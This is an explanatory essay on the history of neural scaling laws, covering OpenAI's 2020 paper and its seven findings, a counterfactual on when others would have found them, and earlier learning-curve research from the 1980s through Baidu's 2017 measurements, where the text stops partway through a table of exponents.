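# Research on predictable scaling before 2020, and when scaling laws would have been found without OpenAI's paper

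## What OpenAI reported in January 2020, and what it means to ask when it would otherwise have appeared

A neural scaling law is a fitted equation that predicts a neural network's error from the size of the network, the amount of training data, or the amount of computing used in training. The best known come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues), which the AI company OpenAI published on 23 January 2020. With such an equation, a laboratory can train a series of small, cheap models, draw a line through their errors, and estimate how a far more expensive model would do before paying for it.

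Some of this was already known. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had measured similar curves in 2017, and Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues had published an equation combining model size and data in September 2019. People in several laboratories also believed, without equations, that larger models trained on more data would keep getting better. This raises the question of how much later everyone else would have learned what OpenAI's paper contained if OpenAI had not published it, and how much later anyone would have acted on it. The answer depends on which part of the paper we mean and exactly what we suppose did not happen.

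### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next word or word piece. Researchers call these units tokens, and a word in OpenAI's data averaged about 1.4 tokens. The network computes the probabilities using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means feeding the model text and adjusting all the parameters slightly to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

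The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, or simply loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens of text that the model did not see in training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3, and at one in fifty the loss would be 3.9. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The irreducible error is the part that would remain however large the model and the dataset became.

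Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is approximately C = 6ND, if D counts a token each time the model processes it. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. The backward pass, which calculates the adjustments to the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. OpenAI measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, so this run would take about 1.4 petaflop/s-days.

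A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. OpenAI's law for model size has an exponent of 0.076, so doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^-0.076, or about 0.95. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.85 after one doubling and 2.70 after two. On log-log axes, where each step is a multiplication, the relation is a straight line, and the exponent determines its slope.

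An exponent of 0.076 is small. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the gain from each doubling of model or data size at only a few percent, and halving the loss by increasing model size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The result was interesting because the gain per doubling stayed the same over an enormous range.

### The experiment

Jared Kaplan, who led the work with Sam McCandlish, was both a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University and a researcher at OpenAI. In his talk *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan (2025) traced the project to what he called the dumbest possible question. Everyone in the 2010s said that big data mattered, and he wanted to know how big the datasets should be and how much they helped. People had also noticed that larger models did better, so he asked how much better.

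Kaplan and colleagues trained many Transformers, the network design used in OpenAI's GPT-2, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They trained them on WebText2, a dataset OpenAI had built from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least a few upvotes. It held 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens, and the team also trained on subsets as small as 22 million tokens. A standard run adjusted the model's parameters 250,000 times, using about half a million tokens for each adjustment, which adds up to nearly six passes over the full dataset.

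The results depended a good deal on whether the team counted the parameters in the embedding, the table that turns each entry in a language model's vocabulary (here 50,257 entries) into a list of numbers. In a small model, this table can hold a large share of all the parameters. Models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves when the team counted the embedding, but nearly all of the curves merged into one when they left it out. N in the OpenAI equations is therefore the number of non-embedding parameters, and the sizes above also exclude the embedding.

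The paper's results divide into seven findings. They are worth numbering, since some had been in print for years and others had not.

### Findings 1 to 3: a power law each for model size, data and compute

Each of the first three laws describes what happens when one quantity is scarce and the other two are plentiful. C is in petaflop/s-days.

| Finding | What is scarce | Fitted loss | Effect of doubling | Effect of a tenfold increase |
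|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | × 0.95 | × 0.84 |
| 2 | Data | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | × 0.94 | × 0.80 |
| 3 | Compute | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | × 0.97 | × 0.89 |

The model-size law gives a loss of about 4.0 for a million parameters and about 2.4 for a billion. This means the probability assigned to the right token rises from roughly one in 55 to one in 11. The exponents carry over to a forecast, but the large constants in the numerators have no deep meaning, because they change with how text is split into tokens.

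The evidence behind the three laws is uneven. Kaplan and colleagues give the range as six orders of magnitude for N and eight for C, but only a little over two for D. For the data law, they trained a single model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of different sizes and ended each run once the loss on unseen text stopped falling. A straightforward fit to the runs gave a compute exponent of 0.057, but those runs all used the same batch size (the number of tokens the model processes between adjustments), which wastes some compute. After correcting for that waste, the team got 0.050, which they recommended for predictions.

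The team also tried other curves, such as logarithms, and found that power laws fitted much better. They tested the same models on Wikipedia, books and a general crawl of the web. The loss on each fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2, which was built from Reddit links, and the gap stayed nearly constant.

### Finding 4: one equation for model size and data together

Real projects are rarely short of only one thing. A joint scaling law gives the loss for any combination of N and D, and the OpenAI version, with its fitted numbers put in, is

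L(N, D) = [ (6.4 × 10^13 / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10^13 / D ]^0.103

If the data is unlimited, the second term vanishes and what is left is a power law in N with exponent 0.076. If the model is unlimited, the first term vanishes and a power law in D remains. (The data exponent is 0.103 here and 0.095 in the table because the team fitted the joint equation separately, to a different set of runs.)

In between, the equation shows how a shortage of data reduces the benefit of a larger model. With a billion tokens, it gives a loss of 3.34 for ten million parameters, 2.96 for a hundred million and 2.79 for a billion. With unlimited data, the same models would reach 3.29, 2.76 and 2.32. The shortage adds only 0.05 to the smallest model's loss, but it adds 0.47 to the largest model's and removes most of that model's advantage over the middle one.

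Kaplan and colleagues chose the form of the equation on three grounds. First, a change of vocabulary should only rescale the loss. Second, when either model size or dataset size D is very large, the equation should reduce to the law for the other alone. Third, the harm from limited data should shrink in proportion to 1/D once D is very large, though they admitted that this assumption had much weaker theoretical support. The fit was excellent except on the smallest dataset, where the model had seen all the data after 40 updates.

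This implies that, as a rule of thumb, D has to grow as N^0.74 to keep the penalty from limited data constant. A model eight times as large therefore needs about five times as much data. The team estimated that a billion-parameter model needs around 23 billion tokens to avoid any noticeable penalty, about the amount in WebText2.

The equation has no term for irreducible error. As N and D grow without limit, the predicted loss goes to zero, which is impossible for human language. The team wrote that the trends must level off eventually, but they saw no sign of this in their data and left the term out.

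### Finding 5: the shape of the model matters little

Designers of neural networks had spent years working out how deep and wide to make them. Kaplan and colleagues held N fixed and varied the number of layers, their width and the number of attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that relate one token to others), and the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Only extreme cases, such as a network with a single layer, departed from the trend the other models followed.

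The team found that the proportions of a Transformer matter little, but the choice of architecture still matters. They also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and these did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but clearly worse on later ones.

### Finding 6: larger models learn more from each token

A larger model reaches a given loss in fewer training steps and with fewer tokens. A very large model needed almost 100 times less data than the smallest model that could reach the same loss. Many people would have guessed the opposite, reasoning that a model with more parameters to set should need more examples.

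### Finding 7: how to divide a fixed budget

Since C is roughly 6ND, anyone with a fixed amount of compute must choose between training a larger model on less data and a smaller model on more. The compute-optimal allocation is the split that gives the lowest loss. OpenAI reported that N should grow in proportion to C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should be more than five times as large and the data not quite doubled. At one petaflop/s-day, the fitted rule gives about 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. At a thousand petaflop/s-days, it gives about 200 billion parameters but only 130 billion tokens.

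The team got there in two ways that agreed. They looked at which model size did best at each level of compute, and they also derived the rule from one more equation, for the loss of a model partway through training:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of adjustments, corrected for batch size. The first term is the loss a model of this size would reach if training went on forever, and the second is the extra loss that remains because training stops. With compute fixed, a larger N means the model reads fewer tokens. Minimising the sum, with a further formula for the best batch size, gives N proportional to C^0.71, close to the measured exponent of 0.73.

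The derivation also implies that training should stop when the loss is about 10% above the lowest the model would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues guessed that researchers usually continued until it was within about 2%. They calculated that stopping early with a model 2.7 times as large would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

*Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this is odd, because data has the larger exponent in the table above, so doubling the data helps more than doubling the parameters. It explains the preference for parameters by finding 6, that large models learn more from each token. The training equation also accounts for it. The second term's exponent is 0.76, ten times that of the first, so a small increase in training steps is enough to shrink the second term in proportion to the first. Most of any new compute therefore goes to model size, which determines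 the first term.

This finding had the most direct consequences of the seven for what a laboratory should build, and it was also the one whose numbers turned out to be wrong. Researchers corrected them in 2022, in favour of much more data. Two weaknesses were visible in the paper itself. The team noted that short training runs may work better with a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step), which they had not tried. They also found that the rule contradicts their other results when extrapolated far enough. Data that grows as C^0.27 falls increasingly short of the N^0.74 that finding 4 requires, and somewhere around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens the compute law predicts a lower loss than is consistent with the data law. They estimated that this crossing point could be off by a factor of ten either way, and concluded that the laws must break down there or earlier.

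OpenAI's researchers had no theory of why any of the laws held. They compared the laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing individual molecules.

### Two ways for the paper not to exist

If OpenAI had not published the paper, it might have done all of the work and kept it private, or it might never have done the work. People who argue about the paper's effect often switch between these scenarios, which can lead to quite different estimates of how much later scaling laws would have appeared.

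OpenAI could plausibly have kept its scaling laws paper private. In February 2019 it withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 out of concern that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and it later released them in stages. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use that episode to work out when publishing AI research helps those who would misuse it. One of their central concepts is counterfactual possession, in which someone gets the knowledge even without the publication. They list three ways this can happen: the person discovers it independently, someone who has it shares it, or a different group publishes it. A rival laboratory that wants to know how large to make its next model could find out in the same three ways.

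Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the weights, to show that withholding them was futile. Their replication is weaker evidence about scaling laws than it looks, because they knew that the model existed, that it worked, and roughly how OpenAI had made it. A laboratory that had never heard of the scaling equations would have had no such guidance.

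Still, OpenAI would have had trouble keeping the equations secret. Kaplan held a university post, and the acknowledgements thank people outside OpenAI for discussions and comments on drafts, among them Jason Eisner, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. OpenAI would also have gone on using the results. Kaplan recalled in 2025 that the trends gave the team "a lot of conviction" that AI would keep improving predictably, and a company with that conviction builds larger models, which outsiders can see. Outsiders could have learned from those models that scaling up improves performance, though they could not have worked out the exponent 0.73.

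For a few months the private-paper case was simply how things stood. Kaplan says that the measurements already covered many orders of magnitude in 2019, and a footnote in the paper says that Rosenfeld's study of September 2019 came out after the OpenAI work was complete. If the footnote is exact, OpenAI had its main results at least four months before anyone could read them. (The writing evidently went on for longer, as the reference list includes a paper from October.)

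If OpenAI had never done the work, no results could have leaked, and other groups could not have learned from watching OpenAI act on them. Another group would have had to do the research itself, so the delay would hardly have been shorter than if OpenAI had kept its paper private. Its length would have depended on how many groups could have run the study and how many would have thought of it.

Many other organizations could have run the study. Dario Amodei, a co-author who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the team measured the trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, an amount he compared to an academic grant. The whole study must have cost a good deal more, since it involved many runs, but Google, Facebook or Baidu could have afforded it.

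Whether they would have thought of it is harder to say. Kaplan remembers brilliant AI researchers telling him that learning converges exponentially, and asking them whether they were sure it wasn't a power law. The story could mean that the question was so simple that somebody was bound to ask it soon, or that specialists had overlooked it for years and it took a physicist to ask it. This is one participant's recollection from several years later. Baidu's measurements from 2017 count against the second reading, because a team of specialists there had asked much the same question without help from OpenAI.

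Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the argument that another group will publish soon anyway, and should ask instead what policy they would want the whole field to follow. That advice is meant for deciding whether to publish, but answering the historical question mostly means estimating how likely another group was to publish.

### Three dates that could have moved

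The question "When would scaling laws have appeared?" also conflates three events. The earliest is the first publication of the equations, in any field and for any kind of network. For some of the findings, this happened before January 2020, so it did not depend on OpenAI's paper. Power laws in the amount of data (finding 2) were in print by 2017, and a joint equation for model size and data (finding 4) was in print by September 2019. The date for the allocation rule (finding 7) is much less certain.

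The next date is when someone showed that the equations hold for large language models. This is a separate step because a law that fits small networks, or networks that classify images, may fail elsewhere, and without a theory nobody could say in advance where. OpenAI took this step by extending the measurements to models with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the full GPT-2, trained on varied text from the web. To repeat this, a group needed the compute, the dataset and engineers who could train models of that size reliably. Only a few companies had all three in 2020, though more groups could have done it each year after that as chips improved.

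The third date is when organisations began to spend heavily because of the equations. It matters most for the course of AI and is the hardest to tie to a paper. Amodei says his group forecast in 2019 and 2020 that the trends would continue up to models costing $100 million, $1 billion or even $10 billion. OpenAI's leadership broadly accepted this, he says, while "many people inside and outside" did not, although some of the doubters had the same graphs.

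One reason for doubt is that the equations predict loss, which is not what customers pay for. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, and that researchers had yet to check whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks. Several of them, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, returned to this problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) and called the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable specific abilities a paradox. An executive who trusted the 2020 paper's equations could forecast the loss of a $100 million model quite well and still have little idea whether it would write working software.

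Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For scaling laws that zone looks narrow, because most organisations able to spend tens of millions of dollars on one model could also have afforded the experiments that reveal the trend. If so, the paper affected such organisations less by telling them something they could not have found out than by persuading them that it was worth acting on, and a working product can do that at least as well as an equation. A year's delay in publishing the equations might then have delayed the spending by much less than a year, provided that OpenAI still had them privately and built the same products. If OpenAI needed the equations to decide on those products and did not have them, the spending could have slipped by a full year or more.

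## Theory and early experiments on learning curves, from the 1980s to 2017

Finding 2 in the OpenAI paper, the power law in the amount of data, D, has the longest history of the seven. A plot of generalization error (how wrong a trained model is on data it has not seen) against D is called a learning curve. Theorists were deriving power laws for these curves by the late 1980s, and in 1993 a team at Bell Labs used a power law to decide whether a three-week training run was worth doing. But the theory predicted much larger exponents than OpenAI later found, and the experiments rarely varied model size.

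### Guarantees from learning theory

The earliest of these power laws come from statistical learning theory, where the aim is to guarantee that a learner's error is small after a given number of examples. A basic argument goes like this. A learner chooses from a list of H possible rules, one of which is perfect, and discards any rule that gets a training example wrong. A bad rule, with an error rate above ε, survives D examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^D, which is less than e^(−εD). The list holds fewer than H bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below H × e^(−εD). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for ε gives

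ε = (ln H + 3) / D

With a million rules and 1,000 examples, we can be 95% sure that the error is below 1.7%. Doubling the number of examples halves this bound, so the bound follows a power law with exponent 1. If no rule on the list is perfect, the learner has to compare rules that all make some mistakes, and the exponent generally drops to 0.5.

In the Baidu paper, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues reviewed this literature before presenting their own measurements. They credit David Haussler (1988) with an early framework whose bounds were very loose. Anselm Blumer and colleagues (1989), among others, tightened the bounds using the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that a model could label in every possible way. Even so, Hestness and colleagues found the assumptions too strict for real applications and the bounds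 usually loose or even vacuous. The formula above shows why. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent so many rules that ln H is about 22 million, so the formula guarantees nothing until the learner has seen more than 22 million examples, although networks of that size learn to read handwritten digits from 60,000.

### Why a coin's bias gives an exponent of 0.5

Other theorists calculated the average error, which is closer to what experiments measure. The simplest case is estimating how often a coin lands heads.

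If we flip a fair coin D times and count heads as 1 and tails as 0, the average is an estimate of the true value, 0.5. Each flip differs from 0.5 by exactly 0.5, so its variance is 0.25. The variances of independent flips add up, so the total has a variance of D/4 and a typical deviation of √D/2. Dividing by D gives the average a typical error of 1/(2√D), which is a power law with exponent 0.5. The error is about 0.05 after 100 flips and 0.005 after 10,000, and halving it always takes four times as many flips. Hestness and colleagues prove a version of this for the average absolute error, which is about 1/√(2πD), or 0.04 after 100 flips.

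The exponent depends on how we measure error. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that the same coin gives an exponent of 1 if we score the estimate by its logarithmic loss. This loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, and near that minimum it rises with the square of the estimate's error. Since the error shrinks as 1/√D, the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks as 1/D. Hutter adds that the same two exponents apply to virtually any model with a fixed number of parameters, provided it has more data than parameters.

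OpenAI measured cross-entropy, which is a logarithmic loss, so the comparable predicted exponent is 1. The team found 0.095. Halving the reducible part of the loss takes twice as much data with an exponent of 1, but about 1,500 times as much with 0.095.

### What the physicists added, and what they missed

In the early 1990s several groups extended these averages from coins to neural networks. They used methods from statistical mechanics, in which physicists calculate the average behaviour of a material without following each atom, and treated a network's many weights (its parameters) the same way. Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues (1992), and Amari alone (1993), derived power laws with exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on the assumptions about the problem. Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby (1992) reached similar conclusions for simple networks. The exponents Baidu measured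 on real tasks in 2017 were smaller, between 0.07 and 0.35.

A convincing explanation for the mismatch came only after OpenAI's paper. Hutter argues that no model with a fixed, finite number of parameters can produce exponents below 0.5, so the explanation has to involve data of unbounded complexity. Hutter's example is a learner that memorises the items it has seen. If a few items are common and many are rare, as with words in a text, the learner soon memorises the common ones but keeps meeting rare ones for the first time. When the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), the error falls with an exponent of α/(1+α), so an α of 0.1 gives an exponent of about 0.09. This is a toy model, and Hutter says there is no indication that its results carry over to real networks.

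*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), which Kaplan co-wrote, gives a more geometric explanation. When data is plentiful relative to the model, extra examples only average out noise, and the remaining excess loss shrinks as 1/D, as in the older theory. When the model is large and data is scarce, each new example narrows the gaps between the examples the model already has. In a space of d dimensions, halving those gaps takes 2^d times as many examples, so the exponent is proportional to 1/d and is small for complicated data. The older theory therefore holds in the first case, which is not the usual one for large networks. The 2020 paper relied on the older theory for the 1/D assumption behind finding 4.

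Mathematicians had derived a power law in model size as well. One can approximate a smooth function of d inputs by dividing each input's range into steps of size ε and storing one value for each cell of the resulting grid. That takes N = (1/ε)^d parameters. The error is proportional to ε, so it falls as N^(−1/d). Hutter traces more general versions of this result to papers from 1989 and 1996. He says Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan were not aware of the earlier work when they confirmed such a law for neural networks in 2020.

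### Majority votes and parity in the 1980s

In *Scaling and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Ahmad and Tesauro (1988) studied a question very like OpenAI's, namely how a network's performance on new examples is related to its size and the number of training examples. They used one of the simplest tasks available, the majority function, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are on. Their networks had no hidden units (no layers between input and output), and they averaged most results over several simulations.

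With 25 inputs, the failure rate fell exponentially as training examples were added, halving with about every 70 more examples. Decades later, some AI researchers told Kaplan to expect an exponential, which was correct for this task. Hutter's analysis suggests that the decline was exponential because the task has no noise, the model is finite, and each answer is either right or wrong. Under these conditions, none of which hold for language, a network that has nearly learned the rule rarely makes mistakes.

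Ahmad and Tesauro also varied the number of inputs, from about 20 to 60, and found that the number of examples needed for a given failure rate grew in proportion. A network without hidden units has one weight per input, so adding inputs enlarged both the model and the problem. The apparent relation between N and D therefore could not test OpenAI's findings 1 and 4, which concern larger models on the same problem.

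The shape of the learning curve also depended on how the experimenters chose the training examples, even with the same task and network. When Ahmad and Tesauro trained only on "border" patterns, in which just over or just under half of the inputs were on, the failure rate fell faster than exponentially. Three such patterns per input were always enough for a perfect score on the test set.

The same line of work produced power laws involving training time. *Asymptotic Convergence of Backpropagation* (1989) argues that the error on a fixed training set should eventually fall as 1/t, where t is the training time. It credits Ahmad and Tesauro with first seeing this in simulations, after about 20 passes through the data. This result is distantly related to the training term in OpenAI's finding 7, which has an exponent of 0.76. Tesauro's *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning* studied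 a harder task, deciding whether the number of 1s among 32 bits is odd or even. Learning time was consistent with a power law in the number of training patterns, up to a critical number at which it diverged. Neither result gives the error on new data.

### Did Bell Labs discover scaling laws in 1993?

People sometimes credit *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993), a paper from AT&T Bell Laboratories, with discovering neural scaling laws decades before OpenAI. The work began because training a classifier on a large database was so slow that the team could do it for only a few candidate designs. A quicker method, training every candidate on a small sample and keeping the best one, can pick the wrong design because learning curves can cross. In the paper's illustration, the design that is ahead at 10,000 examples falls behind once there are more than 15,000.

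They proposed to extrapolate each curve instead, using a pair of equations (in the notation used here):

test error = a + b / D^α

training error = a − b / D^α

The constant a is the error that remains with unlimited data. Test error falls towards a as the dataset grows, while training error rises towards it because a model can memorise a small dataset but not a large one. Fitting the first equation alone is awkward because a is not known in advance. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes a and leaves 2b/D^α, which is a straight line on log-log axes and so gives both b and α. Adding the two equations gives 2a. A few small training runs are therefore enough to predict the test error of a model trained on the full database.

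Cortes and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. For a simple linear classifier separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9, they used runs with up to 2,560 examples to predict performance at about six times that number, and the prediction was excellent. The more impressive test compared LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, with a new version that had more feature maps (sets of units that each look for one pattern across the image). After training on 12,000 digits, the new version was clearly going to win, but the team wanted to know by how much before committing to three weeks of training on all 60,000. From three data points, they predicted that its error would be less than half that of the old network, and the result of the full run agreed well with this prediction.

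The paper contains the form of finding 2 and the main practical idea behind OpenAI's work, that small training runs can be used to judge whether a large one is worthwhile. It is more careful than the 2020 paper in one respect, because the constant a allows for error that more data cannot remove. But the team extrapolated the LeNet curve by a factor of about five at most, a far narrower range than OpenAI's laws cover. The exponents at Bell Labs lay between 0.5 and 1, as the statistical physics predicted. Harder tasks had lower exponents, which no theory of the time explained.

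Cortes and colleagues did not have most of the other findings. They fitted no law in N or C, so they had no joint equation and no rule for dividing a budget between model size and data. They discussed compute only as something to save. The improved LeNet was presumably larger than the old one, but they treated it as a different design rather than as a second point on a curve of error against size. It is fair to say that Bell Labs found the data law and showed how to use it, but not that it found the scaling laws, because it lacked at least five of those results.

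Cortes, Jackel and Chiang came closer to varying N in a follow-up, *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality* (1994). They trained networks with 3 to 40 hidden units to predict faults in AT&T's long-distance lines, using 14,512 training examples. Test error was lowest, at 29%, with 5 hidden units, and larger networks did worse because they overfitted the training set. The researchers also estimated each network's error with unlimited data by averaging its training and test errors. This estimate fell until about 30 hidden units, then levelled off at 24%. A different type of classifier levelled off at 25%, and they concluded that about a quarter of the cases were unpredictable from the data AT&T had recorded.

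By 1994 the group had measured how error changed with the amount of data and with model size, and had measured an irreducible error that neither could remove. They did not fit an equation to the effect of model size, and the data was so noisy that there was little to fit. An engineer reading the paper would have concluded that a network should be only as large as its dataset justifies, whereas OpenAI in 2020 advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model.

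### A billion words

Language researchers studied learning curves for a different reason. They had begun to suspect that their datasets were far too small. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) came out of work on a better grammar checker at Microsoft. Before developing cleverer algorithms, Banko and Brill tested how existing ones performed when trained on much more text.

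Their task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already shows the correct answer, so the training data didn't need to be labeled by hand. They collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They trained four fairly simple learning methods on growing portions of the text and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Average accuracy across ten sets of confusable words was still rising when the training data reached a billion words. They described the curves as "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of percentage points.

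A companion paper by Banko and Brill, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* (2001), explains why others had missed this. Up to a million words, the usual size at the time, the curve seems to flatten, so a reader might expect only minor gains from more text. Banko and Brill had drawn that curve on a linear axis, where any log-linear curve appears to flatten. In the longer experiment, the worst method with about 20 million words beat the best method with one million. One of the best methods at a million words became the worst at a billion, the crossing problem Cortes and colleagues had warned about. Banko and Brill suggested that their field spend less effort comparing algorithms on small datasets and more on building large ones.

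Error also fell slowly in their results, as it would with the small exponents that nobody had yet explained. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion, and accuracy on "among" and "between" rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. If error followed a power law between those points, the exponents would be about 0.16 and 0.09, far below 0.5 and within the range that Baidu later measured. Two points are too few to show that the curve was a power law.

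The learned models also grew with the data. Hestness and colleagues later estimated from these results that model size grew as D^0.72 for two of the methods. This exponent is close to the 0.74 in OpenAI's finding 4 only by coincidence, because the model grows more slowly than the data here and faster than the data in OpenAI's finding. The comparison is also loose because at least one of these methods stores its training data, so its size is a result of the data and not the experimenter's choice.

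Joshua Goodman, also at Microsoft, published *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* in the same year. Like GPT-2, Goodman's models estimated the probability of the next word, but they used a much simpler method that relied largely on counting short sequences of words. Kaplan and colleagues cite Goodman together with Banko and Brill as early work that found a power law between performance and dataset size.

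### Speech, images and the trouble with logarithms

The first of these results from modern deep learning came from speech recognition. Baidu's Deep Speech 2, presented in 2016, transcribed spoken English and Mandarin. Its developers trained a 68-million-parameter model on different amounts of speech, and Hestness and colleagues describe the fall in word error rate as a power law. The model was far larger than any at Bell Labs, but its size was again fixed. Knowledge of the data law reached both later papers partly through people who had worked on Deep Speech 2. Dario Amodei, its first author, also worked on the OpenAI paper, and Greg Diamos, a coauthor, also worked on Baidu's 2017 study.

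For images, Chen Sun and colleagues (2017) reported in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that accuracy "increases logarithmically based on volume of training data size". Hestness and colleagues call this conclusion curious, since their own image classifiers followed a power law. However, a shallow power law and a logarithmic law look almost the same over a limited range. A power law D^(−β) equals e^(−β ln D), which is close to 1 − β ln D when β ln D is small, and 1 − β ln D is a straight line in the logarithm of D.

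Take a made-up classifier with a 40% error rate that falls as a power law with exponent 0.1, and fit a logarithmic law to its first and last measurements over a hundredfold range of data:

| Data, relative to the smallest dataset | Error under the power law | Error under the logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 31.8% | 32.6% |
| 100 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 15.9% | 10.5% |
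| 1,000,000 | 10.0% | −4.3% |

Within the measured range, the power law and the logarithmic law never differ by more than about 0.8 percentage points, which random variation between training runs could easily hide. They differ clearly only when extrapolated, and the logarithmic law eventually predicts a negative error rate. The same ambiguity affects Banko and Brill's curves, which they called log-linear but researchers at both Baidu and OpenAI read as power laws. Both laws predict that more data helps, so the choice between them didn't matter to someone asking only that question. It mattered a great deal for forecasting a model a thousand times larger, but few people were trying to do that before 2017.

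### How much of the 2020 paper was already there

Hestness and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the field had not yet definitively concluded that power laws should hold across most areas of deep learning. That seems fair given the evidence at the time. Several groups had seen curves that were roughly power laws, on digits, confusable words, speech and images, but each had studied one task with its own methods, and they did not agree on what to call the curve. The exponents predicted by theory were at least five times too large for language, so anyone who used them to plan a large language model would have expected far too much improvement from each increase in data.

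There was even less evidence on how model size should grow with data. The Baidu team called earlier experimental work on this question "very sparse" and discussed only one example, Banko and Brill's. Most experimenters had held the model fixed because they wanted to know how much data to collect or which design to choose, and they could decide either from a learning curve for each design.

The 24-year gap between the Bell Labs paper and Baidu's study was mainly due to limited hardware, not to how slowly such ideas spread. In 1993 a single run on 60,000 small images took three weeks, so nobody could have trained the hundreds of networks needed to trace a law over several orders of magnitude. By 2017 a large company could, and Baidu's team used roughly 50 years' worth of GPU time to do it. Hardware was no longer the obstacle by 2020, so the gap is a poor reason to think that the rest of OpenAI's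 findings might also have taken decades.

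## Baidu's 2017 measurements in four fields

In December 2017, Hestness and eight colleagues at Baidu published learning curves for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They wanted a more dependable way to improve neural networks than looking for better architectures, which they thought too often depended on "unreliable epiphany". A company can also improve a network by buying more data and compute, which is easier to control, but it would like to know how much improvement to expect before spending the money.

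### Shards and searches

The team used much the same method in each field. They picked a leading model and a dataset so large that even a hundredth or a thousandth of it would be enough for useful experiments. They shuffled the data and split it into pieces called shards, which roughly doubled in size (0.1% of the dataset, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on) and spanned two to three orders of magnitude. They scored every model on a set of examples that appeared in none of the shards.

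They then looked for the best model for each shard. On the smallest one, they trained versions of the network with different numbers of layers and units and kept the one with the lowest error. They used its size to guess how large a model the next shard would need, trained a range of models around that size, usually with several batch sizes and learning rates, and again kept the best. They switched off weight decay and similar techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data, because these can reduce a model's effective capacity. For each shard, the team plotted both the lowest error and the size of the model that achieved it against D. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time, and the longest runs took six weeks.

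In translation, the exponent depended heavily on whether the team held the model fixed, as earlier experimenters had mostly done. The team first trained two models, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on every shard. Each model's error followed a power law plus a constant, the form Bell Labs had used in 1993, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. The constant is the error that remains once a model of that size has no capacity left to learn more. When the team instead took the best model of any size at each shard, the straight part of the curve was longer but its exponent was only about 0.128.

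Model capacity also limited the gains from more data in speech recognition. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend up to much larger amounts of audio.

### The exponents

The last column of this table is calculated from each exponent, assuming that the power law continues and that there is no irreducible error.

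| Task | Network | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | LSTM | Cross-entropy loss | 0.066 | × 36,000 |
| Predicting the next character | Recurrent highway network | Cross-entropy loss | 0.094 | × 1,600 |
| Translating German into English | LSTM with attention | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | × 220 |
| Transcribing speech | Deep Speech 2 | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 | × 10 |
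| Classifying images | ResNet | Share of images wrong | 0.309 | × 9 |

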